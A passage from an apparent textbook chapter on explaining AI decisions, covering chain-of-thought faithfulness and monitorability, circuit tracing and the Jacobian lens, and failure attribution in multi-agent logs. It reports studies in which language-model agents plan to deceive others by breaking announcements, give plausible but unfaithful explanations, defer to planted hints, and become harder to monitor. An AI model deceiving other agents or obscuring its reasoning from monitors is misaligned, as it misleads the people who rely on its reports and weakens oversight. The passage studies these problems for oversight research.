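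That is good evidence that the explanations contain useful information, but they might be useful without being faithful. Any sensible account of heart disease will mention chest pain, and a predictor might do better simply because the explanation mentioned it. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the score fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and for Gemma 3 from 35.0% to 33.2%. The models do seem to have some self-knowledge that other models lack. But roughly nine tenths of the benefit was also available from a model that had only the question and the answer, so most of it doesn't depend on the model reporting on itself.

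Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 must choose between driving straight on, which kills four men, and swerving, which kills four women. It drives on, and explains that it won't take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the men and women change places, it swerves into the men. The stated principle is plausible and easy to apply, but it predicts the wrong action. Claude Opus 4.5 does something similar on the same question, so this is probably not chance.

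A model can be asked directly what would have changed its answer. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found that the counterfactual explanations models gave for their own decisions were unreliable.

### Measures that disagree

How faithful a chain of thought appears depends heavily on how faithfulness is measured. In Young's keyword search, about 98% of the responses that followed the professor hint mentioned the professor somewhere, so models seemed to acknowledge this type of hint most openly. But when a language model judged the chains of thought in Young's companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026), it rated only 53.9% as faithful for the same type of hint, the lowest rate of the six types. Young reports that the choice of classifier alone can shift the result by up to 30 percentage points.

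Other researchers keep the prompt the same and change the written reasoning. They cut it short, insert a mistake or reword it, then check whether the model's answer changes. If corrupting a step doesn't change the answer, the answer probably didn't depend on that step. In *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues go further by erasing the information in a step from the model's parameters and then checking its prediction.

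*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) tested how well several of these methods agree with its own labels of which texts are faithful, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On one set of logic questions, the best result for any method and model was about 0.30, which came from inserting mistakes into GPT-4o's reasoning. The same method reached only 0.06 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cutting the text short did worse than chance for two of the four models. The low agreement could come from wrong labels as well as flawed methods, since nobody can look up the true causes of a real model's answers.

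Length is also a problem, because an explanation that lists every detail of the prompt will always mention the hint, whether or not the hint affected the decision. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, which covers 75 models, examines how measures of faithfulness account for this and how far someone can game them.

The planted-hint test may also be too harsh. In the invented example, the professor's opinion might have led the model to write that small planets spin quickly, and that argument might have led it to answer Mars. The text would omit where the argument came from but still contain a real cause of the answer. The technician could check by removing the professor's opinion from the question and adding the model's text. If the model still answers Mars, the argument was enough to produce that answer without the opinion.

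In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) use a statistical analysis to estimate how much of a hint's effect passes through the written reasoning. They find that hints can act through the text even when it doesn't mention them, and conclude that some reasoning that looks unfaithful is only incomplete. A missing mention alone therefore can't prove that the rest of the text is made up, though they acknowledge that their findings don't show that every chain of thought is faithful.

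This correction is fair, but whether it helps depends on what the reader wants to know. She can learn something from the incomplete text about how the model got from small planets to Mars, but if she wants to know why it answered wrongly, the one cause she needs to know about is the professor.

### Good enough to notice

Someone who supervises an agent may only want to notice when it is about to do something it shouldn't, and may not need a full account of its decisions. *Monitorability* is the degree to which a reader or a program can detect or predict an agent's behaviour from what the agent writes. It differs from faithfulness and depends on the reader.

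A chain of thought can help a supervisor check a model even when it is unfaithful. If it contains a leaked answer key followed by a made-up derivation, the derivation doesn't explain the answer, but the supervisor can see that the model had the key and look more closely. Faithfulness doesn't help if the supervisor can't follow the text.

In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had three language models judge other models' analyses of security flaws in computer code. The judges had trouble evaluating the reasoning even though they were given it along with the code, the answer and a reference answer. For DeepSeek-14B, they chose the right label (correct, partially correct or incorrect) in 42% of cases, whereas always choosing "correct" would have scored 53%. Across the three models, they recognised only 4 of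 34 incorrect analyses.

In a second test, a monitor correctly identified when a hint from an authority had changed the answer. But a simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so Li and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the chain of thought. A fair test of monitorability therefore has to compare monitors with and without access to the reasoning.

Training may make a model's written reasons more informative. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives an example in which a trained model argues for "yes", writes that it is deferring to the user's opinion, and answers "no". A reader can correctly predict that it would have answered "yes" if the user hadn't expressed an opinion.

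### What developers disclose

Outside researchers usually can't run these tests on the most capable models because developers don't publish the full chains of thought, partly to keep competitors from training their own models on the text. Most of what the public knows comes from the reports that developers release with each model.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, is substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than earlier models and can complete a much larger set of tasks without any chain of thought. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, treat this report as the most notable of several recent warnings. Anthropic has raised similar concerns, particularly about its Mythos models. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models, though it still considers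 the reasoning legible and informative.

The two parts of OpenAI's statement are consistent. If a model needs to write down intermediate results to solve a problem, its text has to contain at least some of the work. If it can solve the problem without writing anything, its answer need not depend on any chain of thought it produces. A more capable model may therefore leave a less useful record, which is another form of the claimed trade-off.

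Davies and Bearman looked for five kinds of information in the disclosures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind:

- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw chain of thought and the relevant details of the model's design;
- how easily a person can follow the text;
- how faithful it is;
- how often harmful behaviour gets past the monitor;
- how much the monitor gains from seeing the chain of thought as well as the actions.

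Each of the five was reported by at least one developer, but no developer reported them all. The developers mostly use their own private tests, so outsiders can't easily repeat the measurements or compare one company's figures with another's. OpenAI's disclosure is still useful evidence because it reflects badly on OpenAI's own product, but we can't use it to compare GPT-6 Astra with a competitor's model.

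### Reasons meant for another agent

When Robot 1's language model sends a message saying its order is urgent, the message gives a reason and is also a way for the robot to get through the aisle. It may work just as well if the order isn't urgent. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, therefore treat deception in the game Among Us as an action that changes what other agents believe and how they vote. Such a message is poor evidence of why its sender acted, even if the sender's private reasoning is faithful.

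A model's private reasoning sometimes shows that it writes public messages to influence other agents. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), GPT-5 mini noted that another agent had signalled cooperation, and concluded that repeating its own public message would "sustain reciprocity". *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) found that agents trading in a simulated market wrote an average of 83.5 words in private comments and 40 in public ones. The agents may have been hiding information in public, or they may just have written more concisely.

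In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly compared private plans, public announcements and actions. In one of their six games, five diners split a bill equally. If all order the cheap meal, each gets 3 points. If only one orders the expensive meal, that diner gets 6.8 and the others get 1.8. If all order the expensive meal, each gets 2.

In each round, an agent writes a private plan, announces its order to the others, and then chooses. A sample plan in the prompts is to announce "cheap" to gain trust and then order the expensive meal. If the agent does this, Shi and colleagues count it as a premeditated broken announcement, because the plan already differed from the announcement. If the plan and the announcement were both "cheap" and the agent then switched, they count the broken announcement as not premeditated.

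The agents played ten rounds at a time. In groups where all five used the same model, GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in the restaurant game but only 15.3% in a game that rewards joint effort. Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 0% to 61.9% depending on the game, and Llama-4-Maverick from 10.2% to 98.6%. More than 90% of the broken announcements were premeditated in the cases where agents broke the most. But when GPT-5.2 played a game in which one agent has to volunteer for the benefit of all, only 4.5% of its broken announcements were premeditated.

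Agents sometimes broke their announcements without trying to exploit the others. In the restaurant, Llama broke 98.4% of its announcements by announcing the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one, and its agents earned almost the full 3 points. Shi and colleagues then put one Llama agent among four Claude agents. When the Claude agents announced the cheap meal, Llama tended to order it, while they ordered the expensive one. Llama earned an average of 0.02 points per round and the Claude agents 2.62. Nobody could have predicted this from Llama's results with other Llama agents.

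The private plans are the best available record of what the agents intended, but they share the weaknesses of any chain of thought. Shi and colleagues call the premeditation "self-reported" for this reason. The prompt also encouraged premeditation somewhat, because it included an instruction to maximise their own outcome and separate questions about what they would do and what they would announce.

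An agent also received its plan again before its final choice, so a researcher could test whether the plan affects that choice by changing "expensive" to "cheap" in the plan and checking whether the agent orders a different meal. If it does, the plan is part of the reason for the order. The researcher still wouldn't know why the network wrote that plan.

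## Tracing a decision through a language model's internal computation

A diner agent's written plan may explain why it ordered the expensive meal, but the plan itself results from the network's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing its input. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to explain these numbers in a way a person can follow.

### Neurons and features

Tracing a decision could start with the single neuron, a small unit in the network that outputs one number. Neurons in language models are typically active for several unrelated things, so a technician usually can't read a decision from them as she would read a log. She could if, for example, one neuron were active whenever the text concerned urgency and another whenever it concerned crates.

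A single neuron can respond to unrelated concepts, likely because a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, which researchers call *superposition*. Suppose a model has two neurons for three concepts. "Crate" activates the first, "battery" activates the second and "urgent" activates both. A technician who looks only at the first neuron can't tell a crate from an urgent order. Looking at both neurons works only if crates and batteries rarely appear together, because together they activate the same neurons as "urgent".

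A *feature* is a pattern of activity that ideally corresponds to one concept, such as "urgent". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) admit in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that this notion is still fuzzy. To find features, researchers train a second network that has a huge number of features available but can use only a few at a time. They don't specify which concepts the network should look for, so they have to work out afterwards what a feature means, mainly by reading texts in which it is active.

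### From a prompt to a graph

In March 2025, Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method for linking features into a map of how a model produces one word. Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. In one test, they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin", and the researchers wanted to know whether it had first identified the state as Texas or had memorised the answer.

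They first train a readable replacement for parts of the network. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a block of neurons processes the information at each position. The replacement stands in only for the blocks of neurons. Its training minimises, roughly,

$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{penalty for active features}),$$

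where $y^{\ell}$ is the output of the neurons in layer $\ell$ and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the replacement's version of it. CORELS weighs a rule list's errors against its length in the same way. The replacement for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on average for each token (a word or part of a word).

Next, the researchers run the prompt and record which features are active. They copy the model's attention unchanged and, wherever the replacement's output differs from the model's, add an error term to make up the difference. These steps guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the model on this prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

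The third step is to compute how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. If feature $s$ has activity $a_s$, and its connection to feature $t$ has the weight $w_{s \to t}$, the contribution is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

With attention held fixed, a feature's input is the sum of the contributions to it. In an invented example, a "say Austin" feature receives $4 \times 0.5 = 2$ from a "Texas" feature and $3 \times 0.2 = 0.6$ from a "capital" feature, so Texas accounts for about three quarters of its input. These contributions are the links in an *attribution graph*, whose nodes are the features, the error terms, the words of the prompt and the possible outputs.

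Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so a program prunes the graph to the nodes and links that influence the output most. This usually removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by about a fifth. The researchers then group related features by hand. In the Dallas graph, one path runs from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", and another runs directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

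So far, the graph describes only the replacement model, so Rudin's warning about imitations applies. The last step is a counterfactual test in the original model. When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". These results are much better evidence than the graph alone that the model's answer depended on Texas.

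### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, in which a man sees a carrot and has to "grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Because a language model produces one word at a time, the researchers expected it to write a sensible line and choose a rhyming word only at the end.

Instead, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The graph for the word "like" also led back to the "rabbit" features, so the planned ending seemed to affect the words before it. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a differently worded line that ended in "habit". They also tried replacing the planned word with "green" at each position in turn, and this worked only at the line break.

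The researchers then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One of the lines they present as a success ends in "hare", which suggests that the "rabbit" feature relates to the animal as well as the word. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The replacement model may have missed these features in the other poems, or the language model may not always plan.

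A model can therefore have a plan that doesn't appear in its text. Shi and colleagues could collect private plans from the diner agents because the prompt asked for them. Nobody asked Haiku for a plan, and a reader with only the finished poem couldn't tell whether the model had chosen "rabbit" first or last.

### Adding 36 and 59

When Haiku adds 36 and 59 to get 95, its graph contains two main parallel routes. One estimates the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives about 92. The other adds only the last digits, 6 and 9, which gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

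When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the last-digit route changed and the rough route stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

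Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It answered that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced the 95 in this longer conversation too and found the same two routes. The schoolbook method does give 95, but it apparently isn't how the model found the answer, so the explanation is plausible but not faithful.

According to "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", Haiku's explanation of how it adds differs from how it actually adds because it learned the two skills differently. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add because training adjusted its weights until the answers were good. Haiku uses one network for both, unlike Lipton's example, in which one model acted and another explained.

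The schoolbook steps are valid, so a user can still check the sum with them. But a user who believed the model had followed those steps would expect mistakes mainly in sums with a carry. If the graph is right, a poor rough estimate could just as easily cause a mistake in 32 + 41, which has no carry.

The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in other texts, including a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year 1995. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 can be calculated as 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. Few people would guess from the text alone that the model had calculated the year by addition.

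The experiments with planted hints could show that a hint had changed an answer, but not how. Another graph helps show how this happened in one case. Haiku was asked to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user said they had got 4. Haiku can't compute this cosine directly. The graph indicates that it divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4 and 5 moved its answer away from 0.8. But the graph doesn't explain why the model used the user's number.

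### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published cases from these successes, and even in those cases they think they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

The replacement is also only an approximation of the original model. Ameisen and colleagues found that, without the error terms, the best replacement for a small 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original 50% of the time. This probably understates the overall agreement, because the test included only tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. For Haiku, they report a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

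In a sense, this directly measures the claimed trade-off, since the replacement is more readable than the original network but performs noticeably worse. But an agent can still run on the original model and lose no performance, and researchers bear the considerable cost of training the replacement.

The method's biggest gap is attention, which it copies from the model without explaining. In one example, Haiku had to choose the year the Second World War ended from 1776 (A), 1945 (B) and 1865 (C). The graph traces the answer "B" to features that were active on option B, but it doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. In another example, the researchers scrambled the spelling and capitals of a request for malicious software. The model refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source.

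The suppression tests are less strict than they may sound. The researchers usually suppressed whole groups of features, checked only whether the effects went in the expected direction, and chose the layers where the effect on the output was largest. In a broader check on pairs of features, the graph's predicted influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of suppression, which is fairly good, but predictions became much worse for effects many layers later.

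The labels given to features can also be wrong. For addition, the researchers could check each feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and they found that they had mislabelled several when working only from example texts. Mistakes could be worse for a feature labelled "urgent" or "polite", because there is no complete set of cases to check it against.

Lindsey and colleagues thought the method might help check models for hidden goals, but they cautioned against relying on it for this. They thought it quite likely that the method would miss the computation that mattered.

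### Words that a model is ready to write

In May 2025, Anthropic released a version of the tools for models with public weights (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Researchers from EleutherAI, Goodfire AI, Google DeepMind and other organisations then replicated and extended the work, according to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts such graphs. Some of this work stayed close to the original examples. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, for instance, uses short factual prompts and a small model, Gemma-2-2B.

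In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a different method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). They asked which words a given set of activations makes the model more likely to write, now or later in the text. They did not use a replacement network.

Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the model's activations at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. A small change to them also changes the activations in the last layer, from which the model picks its words. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts and over all later positions $t'$:

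$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Multiplying the activations by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every word in its vocabulary, and the highest-scoring words are the readout. The technique is called the *Jacobian lens* because "Jacobian" is the mathematical name for a table of derivatives like $J_\ell$. Averaging over many prompts is meant to pick out concepts that the model could put into words, whether or not it does so in the present text.

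One prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The readout in the middle layers contains "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" part of the activations with "ant" and left the rest unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

The main test used 50 prompts of this kind, each with one unspoken intermediate step. Swapping the intermediate concept produced the answer that matched the new concept in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The swap had its effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer directly, which makes it unlikely that the "ant" pattern simply contains a bit of "6".

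The lens can express part of the activations as a few words. This part never accounted for more than 10% of the activations' variation, but it seems to matter a lot for this kind of reasoning. In a further test with 90 prompts, swapping only this part changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, compared with 28% when only the much larger remainder was swapped.

A readout may still include words that have nothing to do with the decision and omit real causes. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when it had to continue the passage, it went on in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in both tasks, so only the swap could show that it affected the answer in just one.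 In another experiment, the model broke lines at about the right width while no number appeared in the readout.

In its basic form, the lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the network. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which is a useful outside check on the technique but not on the main results.

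### From one word to an agent's run

One experiment by Gurnee and colleagues studied a choice similar to an agent's decision. The researchers gave the model a series of earlier choices between A and B, ending with A, and told it whether the latest outcome had made it "happy" or "sad". It then had to choose again. Words like "repeat" appeared in the readout after a good outcome and words like "switch" after a bad one. Swapping the two strategies reversed the choice in both directions, which showed that the choice depended on the reason found in the readout.

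They also applied the lens to material that agents handle. When Sonnet 4.5 read suspicious search results, the readout indicated a prompt injection, which is text planted to take control of a model. In tests of harmful behaviour, words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" appeared in readouts even when the model hadn't written them. This could be a useful warning for someone supervising an agent, but it doesn't explain the agent's decision unless a swap shows that the concept changed what the agent did.

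Long runs are also harder to explain, because an attribution graph explains one token and an agent may write thousands before it acts. Suppose Robot 2's language model reasons at length and then outputs "back up". The graph for "back" might lead to the previous sentence, where the model wrote that it should give way. The technician then needs a graph for that sentence, and so on. If she needs five graphs and each has an independent one-in-four chance of being satisfying, all five will succeed about once in a thousand attempts ($0.25^5$). The chances may not be independent, but the explanation still gets harder with each additional graph.

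Simpler methods, which estimate how much each piece of text influenced the output, have a similar difficulty. Pan, Liu and colleagues point out in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, a 2026 conference paper, that these methods give the model's intermediate reasoning credit that should go to the original input. The work required also grows with the square of the length of the text to be explained, so ten times as much text takes about a hundred times as much work. The paper proposes a method to address both problems. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) follows influence from the prompt through the text the model has already written. Its "attribution graphs" link pieces of text rather than features, so they can show which message influenced the output but not what the network did with it.

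Deleting the word "urgent" from Robot 1's message would show whether the word affected Robot 2's decision. This takes much less work than tracing the model's computation, and the technician can do it even if she can't look inside the model. Tracing could also show how the word affected the decision. It might have made the model expect a missed truck, or the model might have treated it as a command. But why the model acted on Robot 1's message and ignored another robot's probably depends largely on attention, which the 2025 graphs leave out.

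Parts of the cause may also lie outside the network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent of this kind as a language model and a *harness*. The harness is the program that assembles the prompts, calls other programs and keeps track of what has happened. If it saved space in Robot 2's prompt by cutting an old message saying that the urgent order had been cancelled, no analysis of the activations would reveal the omission. The technician would have to compare the prompt with the message log.

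## Finding which agent caused a failure

In the case of the cancelled order, the technician already knew that Robot 2 had backed up for no good reason. When several language models search, calculate and write for one another, she may start with only a wrong answer and a log of a hundred steps. She then has to find out which agent's action caused the error before she can ask why that agent acted as it did.

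Researchers call this task *failure attribution*. The goal is to identify the agent and step that caused a failure from the run's execution trace, which is the recorded sequence of steps, messages and actions.

### The decisive step

Suppose a customer asks what it costs to ship 12 crates at the current rate. The rate is €45 per crate, so the right answer is €540. Three agents work on the question. The Planner directs the others, the Searcher looks things up and the Calculator writes small programs.

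| Step | Agent | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for the current price per crate and the total for 12 crates |
| 2 | Searcher | Opens last year's price list and reports €40 |
| 3 | Calculator | Writes a program that crashes because of a typing error |
| 4 | Calculator | Fixes the error and gets 12 × 40 = €480 |
| 5 | Planner | Tells the customer €480 |

The crash did not cause the wrong total, though someone skimming this log will notice the crash first. The team would still have answered €480 without the typing error, but it would have answered €540 if the Searcher had opened the current list.

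Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turn this reasoning into a definition. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Now replace the mistaken action at step $t$ with a correct one, keep everything before it and let the later steps adjust. If the new run is $\tau^{(t)}$, the decisive step is

$$t^* = \min\{\, t : Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0 \,\},$$

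the earliest step whose correction turns failure into success. The responsible agent is the one that acted at $t^*$.

The definition needs the word "earliest" because a run can often be rescued at more than one step. The Planner could have noticed the old date at step 5 and asked for a new price, which would also have led to €540, but step 2 came first.

A BDI agent can label a belief with its source, so in a team of such agents the technician could trace the €40 to the Searcher. A language model doesn't attach such labels, and it may use a number from thirty steps earlier without indicating where the number came from.

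### A collection of failed runs

To test whether a language model could do this work, Zhang, Yin and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When. It contains 184 labelled failures from 127 systems that tried to answer realistic questions, some of which require browsing the web. One of these systems is Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents. A program called CaptainAgent assembled the other teams, each for a particular question. The logs from these teams have at most 10 steps, while those from Magentic-One have up to 130.

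Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the logs, or a little under half an hour per log. When an agent had failed to find something online, they had to visit the websites themselves to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these cases by discussion.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues then showed the logs to a judging model in three ways:

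- *All at once*: the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- *Step by step*: the model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- *Binary search*: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then gets only that half, and continues until one step is left.

In the shipping example, a model that reads step by step will get the right answer if it notices the date on the price list. Otherwise, it will probably stop at the crash and not read the next step, where the Calculator fixed the problem.

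These were the first results, with GPT-4o as the judge and without access to the correct answers:

| Method (2025) | Magentic-One: right agent | Magentic-One: right step | Generated teams: right agent | Generated teams: right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| All at once | 53.4% | 3.5% | 51.1% | 13.5% |
| Step by step | 32.8% | 8.8% | 26.0% | 15.3% |
| Binary search | 36.2% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 16.6% |

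Of the three methods, showing the model the whole log gave the best results for naming the agent and the worst for naming the step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues suggest that the model needs the whole log to compare the agents but loses track of details in a long text. For the generated teams, all three methods were worse than chance at finding the step. Reading step by step named the right agent 26.0% of the time, below the 29.1% for random choice, although the researchers write that every method beat chance at this task. On the longest logs, all three methods found almost no decisive steps.

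However, a developer may not need the exact step. Reading the whole log at once gave an answer within five steps of the correct one in 43.1% of the Magentic-One logs. All three methods also correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault. A developer could use that result to decide which agent to improve first, even though the verdict on any single run is unreliable.

### What newer methods achieve

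Those figures are now out of date. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method, EMFA, with ten others on the same logs, again without the correct answers. The ten include AgenTracer, a model trained for this task, and CHIEF, which arranges the log as a graph of causes.

| Method | Magentic-One: right agent | Magentic-One: right step | Generated teams: right agent | Generated teams: right step |
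|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgenTracer | 63.8% | 20.7% | 63.7% | 37.3% |
| CHIEF | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

The best method, EMFA, now identifies the right agent in about three quarters of the Magentic-One logs and the right step in about a third. It used GPT-4o, the same model as in the first tests, so most of the improvement must come from how the method organises the work. It did somewhat worse with three other models, including the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Liao and colleagues did not try it with the strongest commercial models of 2026, which might do better.

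The lead over CHIEF is less impressive than it looks, because the difference between 29.3% and 32.8% is only two of the 58 Magentic-One logs. EMFA also follows written rules for borderline cases, such as whether to blame the agent that wrote a bad plan or the one that carried it out. These rules may partly reflect how three particular experts preferred to assign blame.

Results for the same method can also differ a lot between papers. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, ran AgenTracer on part of the logs from the generated teams, using four other underlying models. AgenTracer found the right step in at most 11.9% of cases, compared with the 37.3% in the table.

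### Following a wrong price through the log

Many newer methods try to work out which steps depended on which. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) does this without training a model.

A language model first lists every step that looks faulty, including small faults that later steps may have repaired. It then draws arrows between steps. An arrow from step $p$ to step $q$ has to pass three tests:

- Step $p$ came before step $q$.
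- Step $q$ would not have happened without step $p$.
- Step $p$ was enough to bring about step $q$.

In the shipping example, the arrow from step 2 to step 4 passes. The Calculator wouldn't have arrived at €480 without the reported price of €40, and 12 crates at that price come to €480. An arrow from the crash to the final answer fails the second test, because the Planner would have answered €480 anyway. But an arrow from the crash to step 4 is defensible, since the Calculator wrote its second program only because the first one had crashed. The graph therefore narrows down the possible causes of the failure but doesn't determine which one is responsible.

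Next, the model uses the graph, the whole log and the correct answer to propose a decisive step. To test the proposal, it follows the arrows forwards and backwards and considers what would have happened if the agents had acted correctly up to some step $i$. If $\hat{\tau}_j$ is the corrected version of step $\tau_j$, the altered log is

$$\tilde{T}^{(i)} = (\hat{\tau}_1, \dots, \hat{\tau}_i, \tau_{i+1}, \dots, \tau_n).$$

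The model predicts the outcome of this log, and a program measures how close the prediction is to the correct answer. With $i = 1$, the prediction should still be €480. With $i = 2$, it should rise to €540, which suggests that the Searcher caused the failure. But the altered log still contains the old step 4, in which the Calculator multiplies by 40, so the model's prediction must account for the Calculator using the new price instead.

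Wang and colleagues report that DCFA found the right step up to 8.27% more often than earlier methods. The results for EMFA show more clearly how much a graph helps. EMFA traces information back from the final answer to its sources, then works forwards to mark where an error arose, spread or disappeared. It also looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without making progress.

When Liao and colleagues removed the part of EMFA that follows errors, it found the right step in only one of the 58 Magentic-One logs. This result exaggerates the value of the graph, because the remaining part could only suggest steps from loops. A fairer comparison is with a version in which the model picked suspects directly from the log and the final check stayed the same. That version identified the right agent in 53.45% of those logs and the right step in 18.97%, so analyzing errors and loops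 together added about 21 percentage points for agents and 14 for steps.

This kind of graph is also easier to check than a verdict alone. The technician can look up steps 2 and 4 in the log and decide whether one depended on the other. She can't see why the model drew the arrow, but she doesn't need to if the log supports it.

### A model trained to find the step

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, trained a fairly small language model, Qwen3-8B, to read logs and identify the decisive step. Training required thousands of logs with known answers, far more than experts could label by hand, so the researchers labelled them automatically.

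For failed runs, the researchers gave a stronger model the log and the correct solution. The model proposed a correction for the first step, and the researchers reran the team from there. If the team still failed, they tried the second step, and so on. They labelled the first step whose correction led to success as the decisive one. They also took successful runs, deliberately spoiled one step and reran the rest. If the team then failed, they labelled the spoiled step as decisive.

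During training, the model earned a reward for each guess. If $\hat{t}$ is the step it named, the reward was

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\text{right agent}] + \tfrac{1}{2}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\hat{t}-t^*)^2}{2}\right),$$

where the bracket is 1 or 0. Naming the right agent but missing the step by one earns about 0.80, and missing it by three earns about 0.51. This lets the model learn from near misses. A badly formatted answer earned nothing.

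Training raised the share of Magentic-One logs in which Qwen3-8B identified the step that caused the failure from 3.5% to 20.7%. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger general model, reached 19.0%, one log fewer. On the logs from generated teams, Claude Sonnet 4 was slightly ahead, 38.8% to 37.3%. The trained model's main advantage is therefore its lower running cost.

One of the published cases resembles the shipping example. A team of agents had to find the region with the highest sales of infant formula in the first quarter of 2024, but named the wrong one. The untrained Qwen3-8B attributed the failure to a program crash at step 6. AgenTracer attributed it to step 2, where the web-browsing agent had fetched a file with the wrong date. The log contained no evidence of this until step 11.

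Zhang, Wang and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on labels. They gave AgenTracer's written analysis to teams that had failed and let them try again, which raised their results by 4.8% to 14.2%. Two older ways of generating feedback with GPT-4.1 helped less or made results worse. This is good evidence that the analysis was useful, but a team can benefit from sensible advice that misidentifies the step that caused the failure. A language model's written analysis also doesn't necessarily show how the model reached its conclusion.

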